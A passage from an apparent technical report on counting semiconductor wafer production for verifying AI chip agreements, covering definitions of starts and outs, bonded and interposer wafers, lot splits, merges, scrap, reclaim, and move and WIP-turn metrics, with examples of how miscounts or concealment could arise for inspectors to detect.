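| Electrical acceptance test | 9,600 | 400 waiting for final inspection and packing |
| Transfer to finished stock | 9,200 | 1,200 in the stockroom |
| Shipment | 8,000 | |

The highest and lowest totals differ by 2,000 wafers, enough for 120,000 large dies before yield loss. The monthly difference should shrink once the fab is running steadily, because each month it also ships wafers left over from the month before.

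Changing the definition is riskier than choosing an unusual one. If this fab counts shipments in its first month and switches to the last process step in its second, 1,900 good or untested wafers will never appear in any month's total, because they finished processing in the first month but hadn't shipped by the end of it. The opposite switch would count them twice. An agreement should forbid such changes or require a count, on the day of the switch, of the wafers between the two events.

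The electrical acceptance test checks whether the manufacturing process went as planned by measuring small test structures, usually in the gaps between dies, at a few places on each wafer. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post about fab data, explains that some fabs run electrical tests near the end of the line because they would otherwise wait weeks for the results of the final test. Probe testing, also called wafer sort, is a separate stage that tests the dies themselves and may happen at another company.

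Contracts differ on whether a wafer has to pass the probe test to count. A Jazz Semiconductor contract in Justia's *Fab Yield* compares the wafers a fab successfully completed, "irrespective of probe results", with the wafers it started. Under a contract with the memory maker Inotera, quoted by Law Insider, a wafer is "conforming" only if it meets its specifications after probing and enough of its dies work. A wafer with ten good dies out of 60 could therefore count as complete under the Jazz contract but not as conforming under the Inotera one.

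That wafer may still leave the fab, because another Inotera clause lets the customer take delivery of non-conforming wafers. Micron's contract has a similar category called "secondary silicon". Counting only conforming wafers could leave out thousands of working chips.

The point at which a wafer counts as out can vary even between orders from the same customer. AMD could order wafers unprobed, probed or bumped (with tiny solder contacts attached), and its contract defined wafer outs as completed wafers "processed for delivery". A bumped wafer therefore needs more work than an unprobed one before it counts as out.

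Some wafers never ship as wafers because the company that makes them also cuts them up and packages the chips. Critical Manufacturing recommends that the MES switch its main unit from wafers to dies somewhere between probing and die attach, the step that fixes each die to its package. A lot of 25 wafers could then become a lot of 1,500 dies, and an inspector who added quantities from before and after the switch would get a meaningless total.

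Shipment is the easiest event to check from outside, since the carrier has its own paperwork. Under Micron's contract, ownership also passed at shipment, so both parties had a financial reason to record it. The contract treated finished products as WIP until delivery, whereas many fabs would move them to finished stock. But a fab can keep wafers out of a shipment count for as long as it likes by holding them in a stockroom. An inspector should also ask how many wafers have completed the last step, and count those that have not yet shipped.

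Stock can also distort comparisons with capacity. Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, divided the wafers shipped by the foundries TSMC and UMC by their combined capacity and got more than 100% in some quarters. Jewell warns that differences in definitions and timing affect the figure. One possible explanation is that the companies shipped some wafers they had made in earlier quarters.

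### Four-week and five-week months

Even with both events settled, a monthly total depends on the length of the month. Many companies divide each 13-week quarter into two months of four weeks and one of five. A fab that starts 7,000 wafers every week then reports 28,000 in a four-week month and 35,000 in a five-week month. The average is 30,333:

7,000 × 52 ÷ 12 = 30,333

The five-week total is 25% higher than the four-week total, although nothing in the fab has changed. Someone who saw only the monthly figures might think production had jumped. It would be worse to report 28,000 for all three months, because the fab would appear steady but the report would leave out 7,000 wafers, or about 420,000 large dies before yield loss.

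Contracts use company fiscal calendars. AMD's measured starts over fiscal months or quarters. Micron's defined "month" as a fiscal month, but its purchase orders listed quantities for the "calendar month". Calendar months also vary in length. At 1,000 starts a day, a fab starts 28,000 wafers in a 28-day February and 31,000 in March. A fiscal calendar made up of whole weeks needs a 53rd week every five or six years to keep up with the seasons, which would add 7,000 starts to that year.

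Industry statistics have switched between weekly and monthly units over time. Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported worldwide starts of about 1.59 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a week in the second quarter of that year. (The article prints the figure as 1591.2, evidently in thousands.) That is 6.4 million a month if a month is counted as four weeks, or 6.9 million if it is counted as 52/12 weeks. SEMI (2024) reports world capacity in wafers per month.

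When the US government drafted limits on expansion in China by chipmakers that took its subsidies, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) asked the government to measure capacity by the year instead of the month, to smooth out normal fluctuations. That makes sense for a factory's capacity, which changes slowly. But inspectors who relied on an annual total might not discover missing wafers until long after the wafers had left.

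Weekly totals avoid most of these problems if everyone agrees when the week ends. Fabs run around the clock, and the production day may begin at a shift change instead of midnight. At 1,000 starts a day, a seven-hour difference in the cutoff puts about 290 wafers in a different period. A declaration should give the exact date, time and time zone for the beginning and end of each period.

### When two wafers become one

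A fab that loses no wafers can still have twice as many starts as outs, because wafer-to-wafer bonding turns two wafers into one. The fab builds circuits on two wafers separately, polishes both surfaces extremely flat, lines up the two patterns and presses the wafers together face to face. The insulating surfaces stick, and heat joins the copper contacts to form electrical connections. The fab then usually grinds away most of the silicon from the back of one wafer. The stacked wafer fits in one slot of a FOUP.

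Many phone cameras use image sensors made this way. One wafer carries the light-sensitive pixels and the other carries the circuits that read them. The fab thins the pixel wafer so that light can enter through its back. Some sensors add a third wafer for memory, so three starts become one out. Some flash memory has its storage cells on one wafer and its control circuits on another, partly because the heat needed to make the cells can damage the control transistors.

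Chipmakers can also bond a wafer of logic chips to a wafer of memory, which gives the processors very short connections to their data. TSMC similarly bonded a wafer of processors to a wafer of circuits that help deliver power for Graphcore's Bow, a 2022 AI processor. An inspector looking for AI chips could therefore find stacked wafers in logic fabs as well as in memory plants.

If a sensor fab starts 10,000 pixel wafers and 10,000 logic wafers and bonds each pixel wafer to a logic wafer, it has 20,000 starts and 10,000 outs, even if every wafer survives. An inspector who didn't know about the bonding would think 10,000 wafers were missing.

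A fab that makes both stacked and ordinary wafers is harder to check. Say it starts 20,000 wafers and makes 5,500 stacked wafers and 9,000 ordinary ones. It could declare 6,000 stacked and 8,000 ordinary. The declaration would still add up, because (2 × 6,000) + 8,000 = 20,000, but 1,000 ordinary wafers would be missing from it. To catch this, the inspector would have to count the stacked wafers separately and find 5,500 instead of 6,000.

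The two halves may also come from different companies. If a sensor maker buys 10,000 finished logic wafers from a foundry and bonds them to 10,000 of its own pixel wafers, each company can correctly report 10,000 outs. Adding these gives 20,000, although only 10,000 stacked wafers exist. The two wafers in a pair could also have started weeks apart, so a stacked wafer has no single start date.

US rules measure capacity in stacked wafers a year for fabs that bond wafers together, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023). There seems to be no common rule for recording the bonding. One workable approach is to count each wafer as a start when it begins processing, then, at bonding, record both wafers as "used in bonding" and create one stacked wafer in the records. The record should keep both wafer IDs, and an inspector checking the pairing has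 to read them before grinding.

Bonding separate dies onto a wafer requires a different way of counting. The maker cuts up one wafer and attaches its good dies to dies on a base wafer, which is still whole. AMD's MI300 accelerators for AI use this method. The maker need not use equal numbers of the two types of wafer. If a base wafer has room for 120 dies and each cut-up wafer supplies 80 good ones, the maker needs one and a half cut-up wafers for every base wafer. Wafers should leave the count when they are cut up, recorded as wafers used in assembly.

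### Carriers and interposers

Some wafers in a fab only support others. One example is the carrier wafer used to make chips with backside power. In most chips, the power and signal wires are both on the front of the wafer. Backside power, which Intel's 18A process uses, moves the power wires to the back. The fab builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, bonds the front of the wafer to a blank carrier wafer, and turns the pair over. It then removes nearly all of the original silicon and builds the power wiring on the exposed back.

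The carrier stays attached and becomes part of the finished chip, so a fab uses two blanks for every wafer out. If the fab counts blanks issued from the stockroom, its starts will be twice its outs. If it counts completions of the first transistor step, its starts won't include the carriers. Either method works as long as the fab reports carriers separately, but an inspector who compares silicon purchases with declared starts needs to know about the carriers.

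Carrier wafers can also cause identification errors. The only supplier's code left on the finished wafer may be the carrier's, so an inspector who scans it could be reading the number of a blank wafer instead of the one on which the transistors were made.

Other carriers are temporary. A packaging plant may glue a wafer to a carrier, a disc of glass or silicon, while it grinds the wafer thin, then separate the two and reuse the carrier. One carrier might go through the plant dozens of times without becoming part of any product, so it should never be counted as a wafer start or a wafer out, although a count of everything in the FOUPs may well include it.

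Interposers, by contrast, do end up in the product. An interposer is a flat piece of silicon with wiring but usually no transistors, and many AI processors use one to connect the logic die to its HBM. Fabs make interposers on 300mm wafers, often with older equipment, and these wafers can have their own lots, starts and outs. In a company-wide total, they look the same as processor wafers.

Interposer wafers can easily outnumber logic wafers. If an interposer has twice the area of a reticle-size die, or about 1,700mm², about 25 fit on a wafer by the approximation used earlier for dies. Before yield loss, 10,000 processors with one large die and one such interposer each would need 167 logic wafers and 400 interposer wafers. Counting both as "AI chip wafers" would give 567, more than three times the number that carry processors. The ratio depends on the design, and some newer packages replace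 the full interposer with small silicon bridges, which use much less silicon.

Some packaging processes also use reconstituted wafers. These are round slabs of molding compound, the size of a 300mm wafer, with finished dies set in them so that ordinary wafer equipment can add more wiring. A reconstituted wafer should not count as a start or an out at the fab, because the wafers its dies came from were already counted.

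Interposer wafers are still worth tracking separately. A packaging plant that receives 400 of them can assemble up to about 10,000 processors of this design. If the fab has declared only enough logic wafers for 8,000 processors, the inspector should ask what the other interposers are for.

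## Following lots through splits, merges, rework and scrap

A wafer may belong to several lots between its start and its out. Engineers take a few wafers out of a lot to test a machine, send others back to repeat a step, and throw some away. The MES records each of these changes as a transaction, and an inspector who wants to follow 25 wafers through the fab has to follow those transactions too.

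Splits and merges change the number of lots but must not change the number of wafers. Apart from bonding, only scrap should lower the wafer count after the start, and only a reversal of scrap should raise it.

| Transaction | Change in open lots | Change in wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Split | One more for each child lot | None |
| Merge | One fewer for each lot absorbed | None |
| Hold or release | None | None |
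| Rework | One more if only part of the lot goes back | None |
| Scrap | None, or one fewer if the lot is now empty | One fewer for each wafer scrapped |
| Reversal of scrap | None, or one more if the wafers get a new lot | One more for each wafer recovered |
| Change of product or route | None, though the lot may get a new number | None in total, but the product totals change |
| Transfer between FOUPs | None | None |

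Fabs use different MES products and adapt them heavily, so a particular fab may do things differently from what is described below. The details come mostly from the manuals of two vendors, Critical Manufacturing and Oracle.

### Splits and child lots

A split moves some wafers from an existing lot, the parent, into a new one, the child. One common reason is to test a machine's settings. Before running all 25 wafers with new settings, engineers may run two and measure the result, so that a mistake spoils only two. Fabs call these send-ahead wafers. *Inheritance scheme for cascading lithography process control parameters technology, layer* (Gould, Singhal and Cui, 2005) describes work at Infineon's fab in Richmond to reduce send-aheads and rework by predicting the right settings after events such as maintenance, hardware upgrades or moving a product to another machine. The number of child lots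 could therefore jump after a week of heavy maintenance, even if the fab made no more wafers than usual.

Fabs also split lots to run experiments. *Method of providing for an automated split runcard processing*, a TSMC patent by Liu, Gong and colleagues, describes dividing a lot into two groups. One group waits while the other goes through experimental steps, and then the groups rejoin. The experimental wafers have to skip any standard step that the experiment replaced. Otherwise the fab would process them twice and have to scrap them.

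Fabs also split lots when a machine stops partway through one. Critical Manufacturing's *Processing Issue Handling* describes sorting the wafers into three groups. Wafers the machine has finished go into a new lot and move on. Any it was still working on go into another new lot and wait for an engineer to decide whether to rework or scrap them. The untouched wafers stay in the original lot. The MES can schedule a merge of all the surviving wafers in advance.

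According to Critical Manufacturing's *Split Material*, staff splitting a lot enter how many wafers go to the child lot, which ones, and optionally the FOUP and slots they will occupy. The software can name the child lot automatically, and a comment is optional. Oracle's field for the reason is also optional. The records may therefore show which wafers left a lot but not why, unless the fab or an agreement requires a reason.

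Child lots usually take their numbers from the parent. In Oracle's software, the child's number is the parent's number, a separator and a sequence number, although staff can change it. Hsieh's *System and method for split lot ID naming*, a TSMC patent granted in 2005, gives an example in which lot A12345.1 keeps its number after a split and the new lot becomes A12345.2. The number shows which family a lot belongs to, but not how many wafers it contains.

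Hsieh was trying to solve the problem of two plants giving different lots the same number, which also matters for inspections. Suppose plant A splits A12345.1 and creates A12345.2. It then sends what remains of A12345.1 to plant B, which splits it again. Plant B's MES has no record of the earlier split, so it also creates an A12345.2. The company-wide system can track only one lot with that number. If one A12345.2 has ten wafers and the other has eight, the company's total will be missing either ten or eight wafers, even though both plants have correct records.

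Hsieh solved this by adding a code for the plant where the split took place. For example, F12345.C1 is the first lot that plant C split from the F12345 family. An inspector can get much the same protection by asking each plant for its own list and identifying every lot by both plant and number.

### Merges

A merge combines two or more lots into one. Fabs merge lots to reunite wafers they separated earlier, or because small lots waste machine time and FOUP space.

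The merged lot has one record, so its wafers need to be alike in everything that record describes. Critical Manufacturing's *Merge Material* requires the lots to have the same product, facility, step and processing state, and to belong to the same experiment if there is one. Neither lot can be on hold or in transit, and the main lot can't have open defects. If the software checks the FOUP's capacity, the wafers also have to fit. A reworked lot may be unable to merge at all if its product has a rework limit, presumably because the merged record couldn't show which wafers had already been reworked.

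Oracle's manual is inconsistent about whether merged lots must contain the same product. It describes a merge as combining lots of the same item, then adds that identical assemblies are not required. Staff choose one lot as the "representative", and the merged lot takes on its characteristics. They can give the merged lot a new number or reuse one from the original lots.

A fab can have legitimate reasons to merge lots that contain different products. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) studies a fab that makes many types of wafer. The fab can merge lots of different types when their routes and processing conditions are the same for the next several steps, then split them again. It would need to know which wafers belong to which product while they travel together, so an inspector should find a list of wafer IDs for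 each original lot.

### Holds and rework

A hold stops a lot from moving to the next step, usually while someone investigates a problem. The MES records the step and a reason code, and the wafers remain in WIP. Holds don't change any totals, but a lot held for six months is hard to distinguish from a banked lot. An inspector could ask for a list of held lots sorted by age and go to see some of the oldest.

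When staff split a lot, the child lot may not inherit a hold planned for a later step. In Critical Manufacturing's software, copying future holds to the child lot is optional. If staff leave the option off, the parent will stop at that step and the child will continue.

Rework means repeating steps that went wrong. It mostly happens in lithography, because the pattern exists only in the light-sensitive coating until the fab etches the wafer. The fab can strip off the coating, apply a new one and expose it again. *An integrated dispatching rule with on‐line rework consideration in wafer fabrication* (Hsu, Sha and Chang, 2009) states that lithography is the only area where fabs allow rework, whereas FabTime says only that rework usually takes place there.

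According to FabTime, the fab generally puts the failed wafers in a "rework child" lot. The parent lot either waits for the child or goes ahead without it, in which case the child may travel alone for the rest of the route or join a different lot later. The wafers in a finished lot may therefore have started in several lots, perhaps in different months. This doesn't change the number of wafers, but an inspector can't assume that a lot's start date applies to every wafer in it.

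### Scrap and its reversal

*Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of course notes, lists the usual causes of lost wafers. Some wafers are physically damaged. Others are processed wrongly because the fab skips or repeats a step, uses the wrong recipe or runs a faulty machine. The fab finds these processing errors through inspections along the route or in the electrical test near the end. Fabs also destroy good wafers on purpose, for example by cutting one open to examine its cross-section under an electron microscope.

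In Critical Manufacturing's *Record Material Loss/Bonus*, staff enter either the quantity lost under each reason code or the quantity that remains, in which case the software calculates the loss. If someone enters 23 remaining wafers instead of 24, the software records one as scrapped even though it is still in the FOUP. A scrap record is much easier to check if it names the individual wafer as well as the lot, time, step and reason.

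The step at which a wafer is scrapped matters because it indicates how valuable the wafer could be. A wafer that breaks after the first few layers has no finished chips, but one that fails an inspection just before shipping may have dozens of working dies, which would make it the obvious target for a thief.

Engineers sometimes find that they can save a scrapped wafer. Critical Manufacturing's *Bonus Reason* calls the correction a "bonus", which adds the wafer back to the lot's quantity. The fab can leave a bonus out of its yield calculations, so an inspector could get a different scrap count from a yield report than from adding up the transactions.

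Oracle uses the word more broadly. Its bonus transaction can recover scrap, but it can also create a new lot at any step of the route. A fab could use this for wafers that arrive partly finished from another site. It could also add 25 wafers near the end of the route without any record of their start. An inspector should ask for a list of every bonus transaction and match each one to an earlier scrap record for the same wafer, or to a delivery. IFS's *Cancel Co-Product Scrap*, from a manual for general manufacturing software, describes a safer design in which reversing scrap also updates the original scrap record.

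### Changes of product or route

A fab may switch a lot to a different product partway through processing, for instance when one customer cancels an order and another wants a chip that uses the same early layers. The fab can do this only until the lot reaches the first layer where the two designs differ.

Oracle has separate transactions for changing a lot's product and its route. It can also change the product of a child lot during a split. A lot may get a new number when its product changes, so someone searching for the old number could think that 25 wafers had vanished and 25 others had appeared.

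Converting wafers from one product to another changes the totals for each product but not the overall total. If a fab starts 1,000 wafers as networking chips and later converts 200 of them to AI processors, it will report no wafer starts for AI processors but 200 wafer outs. A declaration of starts by product should therefore include later conversions.

### Moving wafers with a sorter

A sorter physically splits and merges lots. Critical Manufacturing's *Sorter Integrated MES Scenarios* explains how to keep the records consistent with the wafers' actual locations. When someone requests a split, the MES marks it as pending and blocks the lot from every machine except a suitable sorter. It records the split only after the sorter has moved the wafers.

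Without this arrangement, the MES could list two lots in two FOUPs while all 25 wafers were still in one. The opposite can also happen if someone moves wafers and forgets to update the MES. In either case, the total would be right, but the MES would have the wrong count for each FOUP.

After reading the codes on the wafers, the same software can "validate", which compares the wafers' positions with the MES record, or "synchronize", which changes the record to match the positions the sorter read. An inspector should always ask for validation before anyone synchronizes the FOUP, because synchronizing could remove the discrepancy the inspector came to find.

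"Expand" creates individual wafer records when a delivery arrives or a new lot starts. Normally, it turns a lot quantity of 25 into 25 wafer records. A variant adds the number of wafers it detects to the lot's quantity, so using it on a lot of 25 wafers that already shows 25 would presumably give 50.

### One lot from start to finish

Suppose a fab starts lot A12345.1 with 25 wafers. Engineers later send two wafers ahead in a child lot, A12345.2, to test a new etching recipe. Meanwhile, three of the other wafers fail inspection because their pattern is misaligned, and they go back to lithography as A12345.3.

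The new recipe works. The fab etches the 20 wafers left in the parent, and the two test wafers rejoin them to make 22. One of the three rework wafers breaks while a machine strips its coating. The fab patterns the other two again, etches them and returns them to the parent, which now has 24. Near the end of the route, a laboratory cuts up one wafer for analysis. The remaining 23 leave the fab.

| Event | A12345.1 | A12345.2 (test) | A12345.3 (rework) | Wafers in progress | Losses so far | Outs |
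|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot starts | 25 | – | – | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Two wafers go ahead | 23 | 2 | – | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Three wafers go to rework | 20 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Test wafers rejoin | 22 | Closed | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| One rework wafer breaks | 22 | Closed | 2 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Rework wafers rejoin | 24 | Closed | Closed | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratory destroys one wafer | 23 | Closed | Closed | 23 | 2 | 0 |
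| Lot leaves | Closed | Closed | Closed | 0 | 2 | 23 |

The last three columns add up to 25 in every row. Any other total would mean that somebody had made a mistake or removed a wafer. The final count is 25 starts, two losses and 23 outs, under three lot numbers.

The number of lots depends on the fab's rules. If the fab gave a new number to every lot that came out of a split or merge, the same 25 wafers would use seven lot numbers. If the product had a rework limit, Critical Manufacturing's software would apparently block the second merge. The fab would then ship two lots, one of 21 wafers and one of two, and the total would still be 23 wafer outs.

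To check the account, an inspector needs the lot's genealogy, the record of which lots it came from and which came from it. Oracle's *Lot Genealogy* shows this as a family tree and lists each lot's name, quantity and product before and after a transaction. It also warns that a job's history of moves between steps may be empty because someone has purged it. An agreement should forbid purging until the inspectors have a copy.

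The tree should also lead back to the silicon supplier. The US military specification *MIL-PRF-19500P* requires a unique identifier for every wafer lot and a link from that lot to the batch of silicon it came from. A similar clause would suit an agreement on AI chips, but it should cover individual wafers, because lots change too often.

### Errors and what they do to the count

Most mistakes with lot records make the count too high or too low in a predictable way. The last column of this table shows each mistake applied to the 25-wafer lot.

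| Error | Effect | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting child lots as new starts | Starts are too high | 30 starts instead of 25 |
| Counting lots that close in a merge as outs | Outs are too high | 27 outs instead of 23 |
| Recording scrap for a wafer that still exists | Losses are too high and outs too low | Three losses and 22 outs |
| Failing to record a broken wafer | WIP is too high | One loss, 23 outs and one wafer that never finishes |
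| Listing one wafer in two lots | WIP is too high | 26 wafers in progress instead of 25 |
| Starting a reclaimed wafer as if it were new | Starts exceed the blanks bought | 26 starts from 25 blanks |
| Merging different products under one product name | The total is right, but one product is too high and another too low | Depends on the other lot |

It's easy to count child lots as starts by mistake, because a report of every lot created during a month will include them. The safer way for the inspector to avoid this is to count only the wafer IDs that appear in the records for the first time. Excluding lots that have a parent also works, but it would hide any new wafers that the fab entered as children.

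False scrap is the most worrying error because the declaration still accounts for every wafer from start to end, and nothing in the totals looks odd. Suppose a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and scraps 2% of them but declares 3%. The 300 wafers falsely declared as scrap could carry about 18,000 large dies before yield loss.

A missing reason code leaves the inspector with nothing to compare the loss against, but it isn't proof of cheating, as staff in a hurry may leave the field blank if the software lets them. If the code is for a wafer that broke inside a particular machine, that machine's log should contain a matching event. Critical Manufacturing lists an event for a wafer that somebody has removed or that has gone missing. The same event also covers wafers the machine skipped, so the inspector would have to check the wafer's status too.

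Duplicate IDs can make a wafer count too low as well as too high. If the MES lists one wafer in both a parent and a child lot, adding up the wafers in each lot gives one too many, while counting distinct IDs gives the correct total. If two wafers carry the same ID, counting distinct IDs gives one too few. The inspector should do both counts and look at the wafers wherever the counts differ.

Merging lots of different products can hide AI chips without changing the total wafer count. Suppose a fab merges ten wafers of AI processors with 15 wafers of networking chips and makes the networking lot the representative. A report by product could show 25 networking wafers. Unless the fab separates the two products again in its records, the ten AI wafers, with about 600 large dies in total, will leave the fab recorded as networking wafers.

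### Reclaimed wafers

Most of the wafers that fabs reclaim (strip and polish for reuse) are non-product wafers. For example, the patent application *Monitor Data Attachment To Product Lots For Batch Processes* describes sending monitor wafers to a queue for rework or reclaim after use. A fab could also reclaim a product wafer scrapped early in the route.

Reclaiming wafers gives a fab a supply of silicon that doesn't appear in the supplier's deliveries. If a fab scraps 100 wafers, reclaims them and starts 100 undeclared wafers on the same silicon, its purchases of blanks will still match its declared starts. An advanced fab would probably prefer new silicon for expensive processors, but it could use reclaimed wafers as monitors and put the new blanks it saved into production.

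The fab should therefore record a reclaimed wafer as a loss in its old lot and as a receipt in the stock of blanks, with a link between the two records. The supplier's code may survive if the fab polishes only the front. Each round of polishing also makes the wafer slightly thinner, so an inspector could measure the thickness of a few supposedly new blanks to check for reclaimed ones.

### How much scrap is normal

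There don't seem to be reliable current figures for how many wafers advanced fabs ordinarily scrap or rework. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep these figures secret. FabTime has written about measuring scrap and rework, but doesn't give a typical rate for either.

The usual measure of scrap is line yield, the number of wafers out divided by the number in. In the example above it is 23 ÷ 25, or 92%, but that lot is invented and real rates could be very different. FabTime points out that this formula works poorly over short periods, because the wafers that leave in a given week started at various times over the previous months. It discusses three alternatives:

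- Divide the wafers shipped in a week by the wafers shipped plus those scrapped that week.
- Make the same calculation for the shipped lots only, counting their scrap whenever it occurred.
- Calculate the yield at every step and multiply the results together.

These methods can give quite different answers. A new fab with 10,000 wafers in progress might ship 1,000 and scrap 100 in the same week. The weekly formula gives a yield of about 91%, though most of the scrapped wafers were probably weeks away from shipping. Calculating by shipped lots avoids that problem but can count scrap twice. If a lot of 25 loses one wafer and then splits into two lots of 12, and both lots' records include the parent's loss, the fab will appear to have shipped 24 wafers and scrapped two.

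Line yield is the product of the step yields, so it is sensitive to tiny losses at each step. If a fab loses one wafer in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, its line yield is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. If it loses one in 20,000, the yield is about 95.1%. An inspector who watched a single step for a day would probably not be able to tell the two fabs apart.

A fab's own scrap history is probably a better guide than an industry average. The inspector should ask about a sudden rise in scrap for one product, especially if the losses come late in the route. But a fab that overstated its scrap from the first day of an agreement would have a steady record, so the inspector also needs physical evidence.

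An agreement could require the fab to keep scrapped wafers in sealed boxes until an inspector has read their codes and watched someone destroy them. If wafers are broken, the inspector could weigh the pieces, since the pieces of a hundred wafers should weigh about 13 kilograms. The laboratory should be able to return most of any wafer it cut up.

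## Counting moves per day

A wafer comes out weeks or months after it starts, so fabs also count moves. A move is counted when a wafer or a lot completes one recorded production step. According to FabTime, the word is presumably short for "move out", the event the MES logs when a lot has finished at one machine and is ready for the next.

Move totals can be enormous. SEMI describes a leading-edge fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and puts each one through 1,500 steps over about four months. If every wafer makes one move at every step, the fab makes about 5 million moves a day:

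100,000 × 1,500 ÷ 30 = 5,000,000

The same fab could report a much smaller number by counting lots instead of wafers, or groups of steps instead of single ones.

### One fab, four totals

Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day, makes only one product, which has an 800-step route, and scraps nothing. Once production is steady, 1,000 wafers complete the first step each day, another 1,000 complete the second, and so on up to step 800.

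| What the fab counts | Calculation | Moves per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each wafer at each step | 1,000 × 800 | 800,000 |
| Each lot at each step, with 25 wafers per lot | 800,000 ÷ 25 | 32,000 |
| Each lot at each step, with 20 wafers per lot on average | 800,000 ÷ 20 | 40,000 |
| Each wafer at the end of each of 80 stages | 1,000 × 80 | 80,000 |

The fab finishes 1,000 wafers a day in every row. The third row differs from the second only because the fab has split some lots, which raises its lot moves by 25%. A stage is a group of consecutive steps. It has ten steps here, but it could also cover all the work on one mask layer. Some fabs log a move only when a wafer or lot completes a whole stage. The fab in this example would report 3,200 moves a day if it counted full lots by stage.

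### Which steps count

INFICON, FabTime's parent company, sells two reporting systems that define moves differently. One counts only steps that use a machine. The other can also count steps such as a technician's visual inspection, if the customer wants. FabTime says it isn't straightforward to get the two systems' totals to match on the same data, and in 2025 it asked in its newsletter whether a standard definition of a move was possible.

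The customers also disagreed about what counts as a move. One company counts a group of steps as one move and leaves out measurements, because it doesn't want to reward staff for measuring too much. Another counts any step completed on a machine, including a measuring machine. One site counts everything except rework, and has a separate "financial move" that accounts for the value added. Some fabs count rework because the operators did the work. Others decide by whether the rework happened in the same shift as the original step.

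The way a fab counts inspections can change its total a lot, because fabs often inspect only some of their lots. Suppose 200 of the 800 steps are inspections, and the fab performs each of them on 40% of lots. It makes 600,000 moves a day at the other steps and 80,000 at inspections. Its total is 600,000 if it ignores inspections, 680,000 if it counts only the ones it performs, and 800,000 if it also counts the ones it skips.

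Non-product wafers can also make move counts disagree. A monitor wafer processed in a furnace appears in the furnace's log, but the fab may leave it out of its production report.

FabTime proposes an additional measure that all fabs would define the same way, the "value-added complete". A fab would count one each time a lot finishes a step that uses a machine and adds value, which excludes rework. FabTime doesn't expect many fabs to give up their existing definitions. The new measure would leave out too much for an inspector, since undeclared wafers also go through inspection and rework. An inspector would do better to ask for every completed step, labeled as processing, inspection or rework, with the number of wafers.

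### Why managers watch moves every day

Managers can spot a problem sooner from moves than from outs. If the fab in the example takes 100 days to finish a wafer and halves its starts today, its outs won't fall for 100 days, but its moves will begin to fall almost immediately. Each day of reduced starts leaves 500 fewer wafers in the fab. At an average of eight moves per wafer per day, that is about 4,000 fewer daily moves. After ten days, the fab makes about 40,000 fewer moves a day, a drop of 5%. If a group of machines breaks down, moves can fall within the same shift.

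FabTime calls moves the most widely used metric in most fabs and says operators usually pay close attention to their move targets. These targets can encourage operators to raise the day's total by running the quickest lots first, while slower lots that may be more urgent wait. A high total therefore does not always mean that the fab finished many wafers that day.

### WIP turns

A low number of moves could mean that the machines are having problems or that few wafers arrived. Managers distinguish the two using WIP turns, which is moves divided by WIP. An early FabTime newsletter gives the example of a group of machines that normally processes 240 wafers a shift but has processed only 72. If 24 wafers were waiting when the shift began, turns are 72 ÷ 24 = 3, and the machines had few wafers to process. If 240 were waiting, turns are only 0.3, and managers should find out why.

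For a whole fab, turns also give an estimate of cycle time:

cycle time = steps per wafer ÷ turns per day

The fab in the example makes 800,000 moves a day and has 100,000 wafers in progress, so its turns are eight a day. With 800 steps, its cycle time is 800 ÷ 8 = 100 days. This calculation works while the fab is steady. FabTime warns that steps and moves must be counted at the same level of detail. If the fab logs 80,000 stage moves a day, its turns are 0.8 a day, and dividing its 80 stages by 0.8 also gives 100 days. Dividing the 800 steps by 0.8 would wrongly give 1,000 days.

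If the fab also counted 20,000 banked wafers as WIP, its turns would fall to 6.7 and its estimated cycle time would rise to 120 days, even though the fab would be working just as fast.

WIP can be hard to average. In an example from FabTime, a group of machines has 300 wafers at 5pm, 200 at 1am and 100 at 9am, and 700 more arrive at 10am. Readings every eight hours miss the new arrivals and give an average of 200 wafers. Weighting each level by how long it lasted gives an average of 404. If the machines made 1,200 wafer moves in those 24 hours, their turns would be 6 by the first method and about 3 by the second. The WIP of a whole fab changes more slowly, so the choice of method should matter less there.

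Accountants use "inventory turns" to mean annual sales divided by the value of the inventory. An inspector who asks the finance department for "turns" may get that figure instead.

### Moves in a published fab model

Companies rarely publish their routes or move counts, but researchers have built public models of fabs to test scheduling methods. One of the most detailed is SMT2020, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Testbed 2020. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes a draft of it with two products, about 1,050 machines and 25 wafers in every lot.

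They ran lots through an almost empty fab to measure how long each product takes without queues. At full load, the median lot took 2.63 times as long. Applying that ratio to both products gives the cycle times in this table, and from those the steps per day and days per mask layer:

| | Longer route | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 632 | 374 |
| Mask layers | 44 | 30 |
| Time without queues | 28.7 days | 17.1 days |
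| Cycle time at full load | 75 days | 45 days |
| Steps per mask layer | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| Steps per day | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Days per mask layer | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The eight moves a day in the earlier example are therefore realistic, at least by the standards of this model. The model's true figures are a little lower because lots skip many of the inspections. For instance, some defect inspections in the second half of the route check only 10% of lots.

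The modeled fab starts 5,100 wafers a week, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that figure is for each product or for both together. The fab makes up to about 733,000 wafer moves a day if the figure is for each product, or up to about 366,000 if it covers both, split evenly. If a fab's declaration left out the same detail, an inspector's estimate of its moves could be off by a factor of two.

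The mix of products also affects the total. If the fab switched 1,000 starts a week from the shorter route to the longer one, it would make the same number of wafers but eventually need 258,000 more moves a week, or about 37,000 a day.

Published descriptions of SMT2020 give different sizes for it. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) lists 1,314 machines and routes of 242 to 583 steps. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) lists routes of up to 632 steps and, depending on the scenario, between 1,071 and 1,265 machines. Changes after the 2019 draft probably explain some of the difference.

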